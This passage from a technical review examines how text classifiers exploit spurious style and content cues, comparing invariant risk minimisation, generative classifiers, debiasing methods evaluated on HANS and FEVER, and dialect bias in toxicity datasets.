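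Rewriting can also change a text's true label, in which case some of the classifier's apparent errors are correct predictions for the rewritten text. The prompts for formal and casual versions included an instruction for Llama2-70b to keep the original meaning, but the prompts for Shakespeare and Hemingway did not. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how similar each rewrite's attitude was to the original's, on a scale where 4 means 75% similar and 5 means 100%. Formal Yelp reviews averaged 4.10 and Shakespearean ones 4.12. Zhou and colleagues consider this high quality but concede that the labels of middling reviews could have changed.

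The results suggest that the author-style rewrites did some damage. Llama3-8b, trained on rewritten GoEmotions comments, got 74.8% right on rewritten test comments whose style followed the training pattern, but 84.0% right on the original comments, which have no planted cue to help. The rewrites had apparently lost some of the emotion. That loss doesn't explain away the effect of style, since accuracy was only 17.6% on test comments that were also rewritten but with the pattern reversed. It does mean that the author-style scores underestimate what a classifier could do with undamaged text.

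### Invariant risk minimisation

A developer must know what the cue is to drop or rewrite examples, but not to use invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the penalty that Grunenwald and colleagues test. IRM compares sets of training data, called environments, in which the cue differs in strength. Unlike a shortcut, a reliable feature should support the same best classifier in all of them.

Checking this exactly would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another, so in practice developers use an approximation that minimises

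Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the classifier, which gives each text a score. With two labels, a score above zero means "positive", and a score further from zero means more confidence. Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The number w multiplies every score and is fixed at 1. It is included only to measure the slope of Rₑ with respect to w. If that slope isn't zero, a more or less confident version of the same classifier would have a lower loss in environment e. The constant λ sets how heavily nonzero slopes are penalized.

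In an example with two environments of beer reviews, style agrees with the label in 70% of the first and 90% of the second, and content agrees in 75% of both. A classifier that uses only style learns to predict with 80% confidence, the average. This is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so the slopes are 0.139 and −0.139. A classifier that uses only content learns 75% confidence, which is right in both environments, so its slopes are zero.

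| Classifier | Sum of losses | Penalty (λ = 100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | 1.00 | 3.84 | 4.84 |
| Content only | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |

Between these two, ordinary training would prefer style, because its loss is lower. IRM prefers content.

The penalty depends on the square of the gap between environments. If style agreed with the label in 79% and 81% of reviews, the penalty would shrink to 0.04 and training would again favor the style-only classifier. With no gap, IRM reduces to ordinary training. A classifier that scores every text zero also has no penalty, and in this example its total would be 1.39, well below that of the style-only classifier. Too large a λ can therefore reduce accuracy on every kind of text.

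### Nine planted shortcuts

Grunenwald and colleagues ran IRM on three tasks: predicting whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, sorting AG News articles into four categories, and classifying IMDB plot descriptions as thriller or romance. For each task, they created a shortcut in three ways.

In the first, the label produces the cue. They inserted a word tied to the label before common words such as "the" and "of", for instance "moon" or "sun" in book reviews and "pine" or "ash" in film plots. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They also flipped 20% of the training labels so that content would not dominate.

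In the second setup, called confounding, a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word does not match the hidden variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% of the time in the other.

The third, selection bias, uses a feature already present in the data instead of inserting one. The researchers dropped examples until the feature agreed with the label in 70% of one environment and 90% of the other. The feature was the star rating for book reviews and text length for news and film plots, so that most romances had long descriptions and most thrillers had short ones.

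In the test data, the style cue always indicated the wrong label. Training adjusted only a single linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small encoder that was kept frozen. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Source of cue | Task | ID, ordinary | ID, IRM | OOD, ordinary | OOD, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Book reviews | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label | News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
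| Label | Film plots | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounding | Book reviews | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Confounding | News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Confounding | Film plots | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Book reviews | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection | News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection | Film plots | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points in distribution and gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points out of distribution. This pattern held in all nine cases, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on how the cue arose.

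The largest gains came in large part from the flipped labels. An appendix reports results at other rates of label noise. With clean labels, IRM's gain on the label-generated cue was about 26 points for book reviews and 17 for film plots, compared with 56 and 58 at the 20% rate. The gain for news became a loss, with IRM (λ = 100) scoring 73.3% on the reversed test and ordinary training scoring 80.7%. This fits the theory, since a planted word adds little to a topic classifier trained on clean labels. In the same appendix, ordinary training also beats IRM in every confounding case, which is hard to reconcile with the main results. Perhaps those runs used a test set in which the cue had not been reversed.

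Outside the laboratory, a cue rarely reverses completely and is more likely to weaken. The two selection experiments with two classes allow a rough estimate of how far it would have to weaken before IRM became more accurate than ordinary training. The cue agrees with the label in 80% of the pooled training data and in none of the OOD test. Assuming that agreement is also 80% in the ID test and that accuracy changes linearly between the two tests, IRM would be more accurate once agreement fell below 61% for book reviews and 69% for film plots. A developer who expects agreement to fall from 80% to 75% is better off with ordinary training.

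An inserted "moon" is also a poor stand-in for style because it is one fixed word, while formality is spread over vocabulary, syntax and punctuation and overlaps with meaning. Grunenwald and colleagues describe their inserted words as proxies for more diffuse cues. Text length is closer to real style because nobody planted it, and with that cue IRM gained 8.0 points on news articles and 49.2 on plot descriptions. The researchers found a similar benefit with gender in short professional biographies, where the cue is scattered over names, pronouns and other expressions. Across ten pairs of professions, with the link between gender and profession reversed at test, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gain was larger for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, than for pairs like rapper and nurse, where content already separates the two. The training labels again had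 added noise, this time at 25%. Meaningful cues can also be harder to suppress cleanly, as with the actors' names in film reviews.

A developer using IRM most needs a useful division of the data into environments. Grunenwald and colleagues varied how much the cue's strength differed between environments while keeping its average strength fixed. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start reducing reliance on the shortcut, and accuracy on the reversed test tended to rise as the difference grew. They knew the cue and could set the difference themselves. According to their review of earlier work, IRM brought little benefit in language inference when the environments were natural genres of text, and did better when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias. IRM's main attraction is that nobody has to name the cue, and this advantage is partly lost if somebody must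 know the cue to divide the data well.

IRM also requires the rest of the task to stay the same across environments. If the hidden variable's influence on the label changes, no stable rule exists and the method fails. The experiments also train only a linear layer, so they don't show what happens when training can adjust the whole network, which has far more ways to satisfy the penalty while still using the cue.

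### Do generative classifiers avoid the shortcut?

Another proposal uses a generative classifier instead of penalties or environments. Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn how probable each label is given the text. A generative classifier learns how probable the text is given each label, and picks the label that makes the text most probable. To build one from a language model, developers put the label in front of each text during training. To classify a new text, they compare how well the model predicts its words after "positive" and after "negative".

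Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts because they have to model the whole text. A discriminative classifier can fit most of the training data using an easy cue, which leaves little error to push it towards better features. A generative classifier has to account for the rest of the text, so it must learn the content too. In their experiments, generative classifiers had higher worst-group or out-of-distribution accuracy than ordinary training on all five benchmarks, and higher in-distribution accuracy on three.

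However, four of those benchmarks consist of images. The fifth is CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, in which mentions of identity groups are the cue. On CivilComments, the generative classifier raised worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 61.4% but lowered ID accuracy from 90.6% to 79.8%. Rebalancing the two classes reached 58.1% in the worst group, only 3.3 points less, and kept ID accuracy at 90.1%.

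Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, argue, conversely, that a model that has to account for everything in the text also has to account for its style. They tested this on SST-2, a set of short film reviews. Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrote the reviews in Generation Z slang ("lowkey intense and hits different") or mock Shakespeare ("'tis a thrilling yarn"). The split between the styles ranged from 50/50 to 90/10, with the uneven splits favouring slang for positive reviews and mock Shakespeare for negative ones. At 90/10, accuracy in the worst combination of style and sentiment was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2, an early language model of similar size. The difference between the two grew steadily as the style cue became stronger.

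Kasa and colleagues report overall accuracy of about 90% for both, and say they assigned styles at random in the test set. These statements conflict if the four combinations are equally common, because a classifier that fails completely on one of them can score at most 75%. They are consistent if the test set keeps the 90/10 mix, where a classifier that uses only the style would score 90%. The worst-group figures are still informative, and BERT's 27% is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

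The generative classifier probably fails because it adds up evidence over every word. Its training data contains few positive reviews in mock Shakespeare, so it gives each "doth" and "'tis" a slightly lower probability under the label "positive". A sentence may have only one or two words that express an opinion, and many small penalties for style can outweigh them.

BERT and GPT-2 differ in design and pretraining as well as in how they classify, so Kasa and colleagues also compared small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on artificial numerical data, in which the cue agreed with the label 90% of the time. The generative network was again less accurate in the worst group, and its accuracy fell toward chance as they added irrelevant features. A second pair, both transformers like BERT and GPT-2, gave the same result. These findings make it harder to attribute the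 weakness to GPT-2 in particular, though the experiments on text used a single random seed.

The two papers reach opposite results on CivilComments. In the largest models that Kasa and colleagues trained from scratch, worst-group accuracy was 36.7% for the generative classifier and 42.2% for the discriminative one. Part of the disagreement may come from how readily the classifiers call a comment toxic. One of Kasa and colleagues' smallest models scored 88.6% overall and zero in the worst group. A model would get those scores by calling every comment harmless, which implies that about 11% of comments are toxic. If Li and colleagues' test set has a similar mix, a classifier with 79.8% accuracy must be wrongly labeling at least 9% of all comments as toxic. Calling more comments toxic would raise accuracy on groups of toxic comments even if the classifier were no better at telling them from harmless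 ones.

Kasa and colleagues also tried putting the label after the text. The model still learns to predict all the words during training, but it classifies by predicting one more word at the end. At the largest size trained from scratch, this version had a worst-group accuracy of 54.0%, compared with 42.2% for the discriminative classifier, and their overall accuracy was nearly the same (92.1% and 91.9%). With pretrained models, its worst-group accuracy was lower than the discriminative classifier's (40.6% against 44.8%). Learning to model the text may help in some cases, but it doesn't protect against a style cue in general.

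### A style cue that affects confidence

A planted style can mislead a classifier that doesn't measure style directly. Hallucination detectors classify a language model's answers as true or made up, often by the model's confidence. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, trained small language models on invented biographies and asked questions about the people in them. In most of their experiments the planted cue was a surname, but in one it was the wording of the question. They set the probability that a question about one attribute, such as a person's profession, used a single fixed template. The other questions drew on all the wordings.

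When wording and attribute were unrelated, a detector based on perplexity (how improbable the answer is under the model that produced it) separated true answers from invented ones almost perfectly. As the correlation between wording and attribute grew stronger, its performance collapsed, and most of the other detectors declined too. Familiar wording presumably makes a model confident whether or not it has learned about the person. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model. If the model generalises well, it will learn a strong correlation and then be confident about new cases that fit it.

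They also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unknown people, and tied the wording to the attribute only in questions about those people. As the link strengthened, the models refused fewer of the questions they should have refused and answered fewer of the others correctly. Since both kinds of error rose, the wording had made the models worse at telling known people from unknown ones, rather than only changing how often they refused.

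### Content as the unwanted cue

The same design works in the other direction, with style as the target and content as the shortcut. The first section described how Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to tell translations of the Bible apart, with either no passages or all passages shared between translations. Human translators wrote these texts, so the study avoids the damage that rewriting by a language model can do. It also lets the experimenters set the strength of the cue exactly. They define the overlap as

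α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and I(C; S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows the passage. At α = 0 the passage gives the translation away, and at α = 1 it reveals nothing. In their datasets α is simply the share of each translation's passages that also appear in all the others.

With two translations, the results for intermediate values were as follows.

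| Overlap in training (α) | Accuracy with no passages shared at test | Accuracy with all passages shared at test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.5% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on shared passages rises with the overlap until it levels off at 0.8. Accuracy on separate passages is lowest at α = 0.4, 10.7 points below its highest value, and then rises. A developer who stopped at 0.4 would therefore have lost more accuracy on separate passages and gained less robustness than one who continued to 0.8. A partly debiased classifier may lose the shortcut before it learns enough about style to replace it.

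Liu and colleagues also tested how much information about content the classifiers retained. They used a classifier's internal representation of a passage in one translation to search for the same passage in another. The search succeeded more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained at α = 0 and less than 10% at α = 1. The information disappeared gradually during training, and faster when more passages were shared.

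## Comparisons of debiasing methods on challenge sets

Researchers choose planted cues and know their strength, but they developed most debiasing methods for cues that annotators left in datasets by accident. They compare these methods on challenge sets, which are test sets designed so that a known cue does not predict the correct label.

### Why researchers used pairs of sentences

In natural language inference, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in MNLI, the usual training set of about 393,000 pairs, to fit a given premise and label, and an easy way to write a contradiction is to add a "not". *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that, among the words a trained classifier relied on most, "not", "no" and "never"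 had by far the strongest association with contradiction. A model that sees only the hypothesis therefore does much better than chance, even though the label depends on how the two sentences relate.

The other well-known cue in MNLI is word overlap. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment. Overlap is a surface feature rather than a style, because it describes how two sentences match. The annotators' frequent use of "not" is closer to style. Much of the evidence below concerns overlap, but the methods could also be applied to formality, because they need only a weak model that predicts the label from the cue.

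McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the challenge set HANS to test whether classifiers rely on word overlap to predict entailment. They counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support this overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a classifier could label them correctly using a second shortcut. HANS has 30,000 pairs, generated from 30 templates, all with full overlap. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of them (the aligned half) but not in the rest (the conflicting half), as when "The judge was paid by the actor" comes with "The judge paid the actor". A classifier that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50%. BERT got nearly all the aligned half right and, in most categories, less than 10% of the conflicting half.

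FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which a classifier decides whether a passage from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Here too, a classifier can often predict the answer from the wording of the claim alone. FEVER-Symmetric pairs each claim with both supporting and refuting evidence, so a classifier that sees only the claim can do no better than guess. Its two versions have only about 700 pairs each, so an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points from the choice of test pairs alone.

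### How each method changes training

All four main methods start with a bias-only model, which either receives only the unwanted cue as input or learns only that cue. Let b_c and p_c be the probabilities that the bias-only model and the main model assign to label c, and let y be the correct label. Ordinary training minimises −log p_y.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe three ways to use b. Example reweighting shrinks the loss on pairs that the bias-only model solves:

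loss = −(1 − b_y) × log p_y

Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities during training, rescales them to sum to one, and scores the combined prediction:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b), loss = −log p̂_y

Learned-mixin adds a weight g(x), which the main model computes for each text, so that it can decide how far to trust the cue:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) × log b)

After training, developers discard the bias-only model and use p alone.

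Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularisation. They first train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, whose probabilities are t. They then flatten those probabilities according to β = b_y, the probability that the bias-only model gives the correct label:

S_j = t_j^(1−β) / Σₖ t_k^(1−β), loss = −Σ_j S_j × log p_j

At β = 0 the main model learns to copy the teacher. As β approaches 1, the target approaches equal probabilities for all labels.

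The premise "The brewer and the judge danced" entails the hypothesis "The brewer danced". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so the bias-only model gives entailment 90% and the other two labels 5% each. It gives the same probabilities for the premise "The brewer near the judge danced" and the hypothesis "The judge danced", where the overlap is also complete but the correct label is neutral. We assume that the teacher gives the correct label 96% in both cases and splits the rest evenly. The table shows how strongly each method pushes up the main model's score for the correct label, measured as the negative of the gradient. "Undecided" means that the main model gives each label a third.

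| Method | Aligned pair, undecided | Aligned pair, 80% sure of the correct label | Conflicting pair, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +0.667 | +0.200 | +0.667 |
| Reweighting | +0.067 | +0.020 | +0.633 |
| Product of experts | +0.100 | +0.014 | +0.950 |
| Confidence regularisation | +0.091 | −0.376 | +0.619 |

Learned-mixin matches the product of experts when g = 1 and ordinary training when g = 0.

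All three debiasing methods cut the initial gradient on the aligned pair by at least 85%, but they differ in what the main model learns from the pair. Under product of experts, the combined prediction already gives the correct label 90% probability before the main model has learned anything, so little error remains for it to learn from. Confidence regularisation trains the main model towards fixed probabilities for this pair, 42% for entailment and 29% for each other label. The main model still has to rank entailment first, but the loss pushes its entailment probability back down if it rises above 42%.

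### Where the formulas break down

Clark and colleagues justify product of experts by assuming that the cue and the rest of the text are independent among examples with the same label. The earlier two-cue beer example satisfies this assumption. Even if the method worked ideally there, the main model would use only content and so lose the ten points that style added.

Clark and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails by adding tokens to MNLI. A token at the start of the hypothesis usually indicated the label, and a second token at the end showed whether the first was informative or random. When the first token was random, an unbiased classifier would have assigned the indicated label 33% on average. The product-of-experts model assigned it 22.5%, because it had learned to subtract the bias-only model's expected mistake and so reversed the cue. Learned-mixin assigned it 34.5%,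 because it set g to almost exactly zero on those pairs.

Learned-mixin can also set g to zero everywhere, which reduces it to ordinary training. Clark and colleagues therefore penalize the entropy of softmax(g(x) × log b), which discourages a flat distribution. They had no suitable development set, so they tuned the penalty's strength on the test set, and the results with the penalty are probably optimistic.

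Reweighting failed on a different planted token, which matched the correct label only 3% of the time and so was evidence against a label. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every pair, so the weights were almost equal. This seems to be a fault of the formula 1 − b_y more than of reweighting itself. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, derive the inverse propensity weight, 1/P(cue | label), and show that several later methods approximate it. With two equally common labels and a cue that is right 90% of the time for each, both formulas give examples where the cue is wrong nine times the weight of examples where it is right. With the 3% token, 1 − b_y gives the rare examples where the token matches the label less than twice the usual weight. Inverse propensity weighting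 gives them sixteen times the usual weight, but weights that large make training noisy.

### The 2020 comparison

Utama and colleagues ran each method five times on BERT. The bias-only model used hand-crafted word-overlap features for HANS and only the claim for FEVER. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over runs where available.

| Method | MNLI test | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
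|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.6 | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 64.4 ± 0.6 |
| Product of experts | 83.0 | 69.2 ± 2.6 | 83.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.5 | 65.5 ± 0.7 |
| Learned-mixin | slightly lower | 64.9 ± 2.4 | 83.1 ± 0.7 | 60.4 ± 2.4 | 64.9 ± 1.6 |
| Reweighting | – | – | 85.5 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 1.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7 | 69.1 ± 1.2 | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.4 | 66.2 ± 0.6 |

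On HANS, product of experts and confidence regularisation both gained eight points, but only product of experts lost accuracy on MNLI. On FEVER, confidence regularisation slightly improved in-distribution accuracy. On FEVER-Symmetric, the differences between methods are too small to rank them, given the size of the test set, and simple reweighting did about as well as any other method.

With confidence regularisation, almost all of the average gain on HANS came from two of the three types of sentence pair. Accuracy rose by 13.8 points on pairs where the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise, and by 9.3 where it is a complete clause or phrase of the premise. It rose by only 0.9 on the remaining pairs, where the same words appear in a different arrangement, which is the most general form of the cue.

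Confidence regularisation also had a smaller advantage for the cue closest to style. Utama and colleagues repeated the experiment with a bias-only model that reads just the hypothesis, and tested on a "hard" part of MNLI, where such a model fails. Product of experts raised accuracy there from ordinary BERT's 76.8% to 79.8%, while confidence regularisation raised it to 78.3%, half the gain. In-distribution accuracy, measured on the full test set, fell by 1.8 points with product of experts and by 0.5 with confidence regularisation.

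Utama and colleagues attribute the drop in MNLI accuracy under product of experts to missing training signal. In one such model they examined, most of the lost accuracy was on examples that the bias-only model could solve, which are the ones with small gradients in the table above. As a check, they added the bias-only model back at test time. MNLI accuracy returned to BERT's original level, and HANS accuracy fell back to its original poor level.

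This check is consistent with the diagnosis but does not prove it. In the two-cue example, adding the style cue back to a perfect content classifier would also restore ID accuracy, because style held information that content lacked. Confidence regularisation provides better evidence. It used the same bias-only model and reached the same HANS score without losing ID accuracy, so at least some of the loss was avoidable. That is plausible for natural language inference, where a careful reader can usually work out the label from the meaning.

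About two fifths of confidence regularisation's gain on HANS came from training a second BERT to copy the first, a step that uses no information about word overlap. This step alone, without flattening the first model's predictions, raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4% and MNLI development accuracy from 84.3% to 84.6%. Confidence regularisation also depends on having enough examples that word overlap does not solve. The overlap model was both correct and more than 80% confident on only 12% of MNLI pairs. On a paraphrase dataset where that share was 53%, every method lost in-distribution accuracy, including confidence regularisation.

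### When the cue is unknown

A developer who doesn't know the cue cannot build a bias-only model by hand. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) used a very small network instead, on the theory that a weak learner picks up the easy patterns first. This version of BERT, with 4 million parameters, reached 67% on MNLI. The researchers had not specified any cues for it, but in 43% of the 1,000 training pairs it got wrong with the most confidence, it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation in it. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment for a pair with high overlap.

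Training full-sized BERT in a product of experts with a weak learner raised accuracy on the conflicting half of HANS from 26.7% to 56.4% but lowered it on the aligned half from 98.1% to 81.1%. Average accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on MNLI and 3.6 points on FEVER.

The drop in accuracy on the aligned half of HANS cannot explain the drop on MNLI. Pairs with full overlap make up about 0.6% of the MNLI training set, so even a 17-point drop on all such pairs would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. The rest must come from other examples that the weak learner classifies correctly, and it classifies two thirds of the dataset correctly. The main model surely learns legitimate inference from some of those examples. Adding the ordinary training loss back into the objective reduced the drop on MNLI to 1.2 points and kept most of the gain on HANS, where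 accuracy averaged 67.9%.

A stronger weak learner makes this problem worse. With a 41-million-parameter weak learner, the main model got 97% of the conflicting half of HANS right, but only 3% of the aligned half and 28% of MNLI, which is below chance for three labels. It had learned to answer the opposite of what overlap suggests. It would have ranked first on a challenge set made only of conflicting pairs.

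The best size of bias-only model depends on the cue. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, tried models ranging from simple classifiers to full-sized BERT, and trained each one only on examples where a particular cue worked. In FEVER, full-sized BERT was the best bias-only model for the wording of claims, and the smallest BERT was best for the wording of the evidence. For overlap in MNLI, using the smallest BERT raised accuracy on conflicting pairs from 28.6% to 45.3% but lowered MNLI accuracy from 83.8% to 80.0%. Using logistic regression raised accuracy on conflicting pairs to 38.9% and lowered MNLI accuracy by only 0.3 points. A developer needs a challenge set for the cue to choose between these models, and so has to know what the cue is.

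### Masking words and changing the data

Divergence-based regularisation, the method that Li and colleagues propose, looks for the cue in individual words. It first trains an ordinary BERT and finds the three words in each example that most affect the prediction. A small bias-only model then tries to predict the label from those three words. The more confident it is, the more likely the method is to mask them. The main model minimises

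loss = −log p_y + λ × JSD(p on the original text, p on the masked text)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they are identical. The penalty teaches the classifier to give the same answer without the three words.

With this method, HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.6% and MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.5%. Accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.4% on FEVER, and by 4.1 and 3.3 points on the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric. Masking the three words in every example, regardless of the bias-only model's confidence, did worse on all of these tests. Li and colleagues' table lists an earlier method at 68.7% on HANS, although they state that their method beats every other one there. They copied some of the competing scores from other papers and don't report variation across runs, so a 0.1-point difference is not meaningful.

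Another concern is that the method may find more than shortcuts. The bias-only model reached 97% accuracy on MNLI from three words, whereas BERT reaches 84.5% on new pairs from the whole text. The bias-only model received BERT's encodings of those words, and the examples came from BERT's training data, so its confidence may reflect labels that BERT had memorised more than any cue. The penalty also trains the classifier to ignore "not" even where it reverses the meaning of a hypothesis.

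Other researchers change the training data. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports that training BERT on a debiased version of MNLI raised its HANS score by up to 13.3 points, and that adding product of experts raised it further. Deleting the examples whose labels match the shortcut works poorly. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) reports a test that removed all entailments with high overlap and all contradictions with negation from the training data. Ordinary training then reached only 58.9% on MNLI and 54.3% on HANS. The remaining pairs with high overlap were all non-entailments, so the deletion reversed the cue instead of removing it. Trained on the same data, the paper's method, which mixes the internal representations of common and rare examples from the same class, reached 65.3% on MNLI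 and 71.9% on HANS.

### Does "no trade-off" hold across datasets and seeds?

Two runs of the same training code can differ by several points on HANS, because the random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Guide the Learner* (2023), which modifies product of experts, reports a score of 62.9% for ordinary BERT, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Differences between laboratories are larger. The next table collects BERT scores from five studies, including *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) and *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026). The HANS figures for Sanh and colleagues are averages of the two halves.

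| Study | HANS, ordinary | HANS, product of experts | Change on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 69.2 ± 2.6 | −1.6 |
| Sanh and colleagues (weak learner) | 62.4 | 68.8 | −3.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues (logistic regression) | 63.1 ± 3.1 | 67.1 ± 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | 52.4 | 63.8 ± 4.1 | within 1.2 |
| Alavi (known cue) | 59.0 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.2 | −1.3 |
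| Alavi (weak learner) | 59.0 ± 1.2 | 59.8 ± 0.8 | −2.1 |

Scores for ordinary BERT vary by more than ten points across studies, which is more than most of the gains from debiasing. The debiased model in Ravuru and Srivastava's study scores about the same as ordinary BERT in Zhao and colleagues'. Comparing a new method with a baseline copied from another paper is therefore close to worthless. Within each study, product of experts with a known cue reliably improves HANS accuracy but slightly lowers MNLI accuracy. The weak-learner version was less reliable, with a gain of six points in Sanh and colleagues' study but less than one in Alavi's.

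The claim that confidence regularisation involves no trade-off holds on MNLI but not on FEVER. When Zhao and colleagues reran the method, it scored 84.7% on MNLI and 70.5% on HANS, compared with 83.8% and 63.1% for ordinary BERT. The rerun wasn't fully independent, since it used outputs that Utama and colleagues had released. On FEVER, the method scored 85.1%, a point below ordinary BERT, and it was 2.7 points below on both versions of FEVER-Symmetric. The 2020 results had suggested gains on all three. Zhao and colleagues' own product of experts raised FEVER accuracy from 86.1% to 93.3%. This is surprising for a method that takes information away, and it conflicts with the losses that Utama and colleagues and Sanh and colleagues found.

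The ranking of methods also depends on the task. Ravuru and Srivastava compared product of experts with a method that freezes the network and retrains only its last layer on balanced groups. On HANS, product of experts did best and retraining the last layer did not help. On CivilComments, the toxicity dataset from the previous section, retraining the last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while product of experts reached 66.0%.

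Better pretrained models have less to gain from debiasing on HANS. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 74.5% with ordinary training in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, and product of experts added 3.5 points. In Alavi's experiments, the newer DeBERTa-v3 scored 77.3% without debiasing. Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger model that Alavi prompted without any training on MNLI, scored 82.2% on HANS but only 73.8% on MNLI. However, better pretraining doesn't help with every cue. On CivilComments, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy with ordinary training was 3.3 points lower than BERT's.

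The most relevant result for style comes from a test other than HANS. Alavi had a language model rewrite MNLI pairs in 12 ways that should preserve the label, including changes of style, formatting, length and names. Ordinary BERT changed its answer on 10.9% of the rewrites. Product of experts changed its answer on 11.8%, so although it had learned to resist word overlap and gained almost 11 points on HANS, it was no more stable than ordinary BERT when the wording changed in other ways. Training BERT on such rewrites lowered its rate of changed answers to 8.8%, left MNLI accuracy at 84.5% and raised HANS accuracy to 64.7%. The drop in changed answers is partly due to the training and test rewrites following the same 12 instructions.

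## Studies of style that occurs naturally: dialect, news writing and reviews

Unlike the accidental cues in MNLI and FEVER, many style cues occur naturally in writing. Speakers of a dialect use it in ordinary messages, newspapers have house styles, and reviewers often end with a score out of ten. Datasets of such writing contain these cues at their natural strength, and a test on new data changes them about as much as real use would. But style, topic and source then change together. A tabloid differs from a broadsheet in its subjects as well as its tone, so a debiased classifier that does better on a new outlet may have stopped relying on either, and researchers cannot attribute the gain to style alone. They can separate style from topic by rewriting texts, but this brings back some of the artificiality of planted cues.

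### Dialect and the labels for toxic language

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English common among African Americans, though many use it only in some settings or not at all. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) show in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that a toxicity classifier can badly misjudge it. Perspective, a public scoring tool, rated "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

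Dialect bias in offensive-language classifiers starts with the labels in their training data. Sap and colleagues estimated the dialect of each tweet in two widely used training sets, using a model built from 60 million tweets and census data. African American English (AAE) correlated with the label "offensive" in the first set (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (r = 0.35). A classifier trained on the first set flagged as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. Its accuracy was still higher on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%).

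These figures imply that annotators had labelled at least 88% of the AAE tweets offensive. The classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets, but its total error on AAE tweets was only 5.7%, so at most about 12% of them (5.7 / 46.3) can have been inoffensive. With such data, a classifier can flag nearly everything in the dialect and make few mistakes. Dialect is not the only reason the share is so high, since the tweets were collected by searching for terms from a database of hate speech. On a general collection of tweets, classifiers trained on either set were still about twice as likely to call AAE tweets offensive or abusive. This is evidence of bias if the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, which Sap and colleagues assume.

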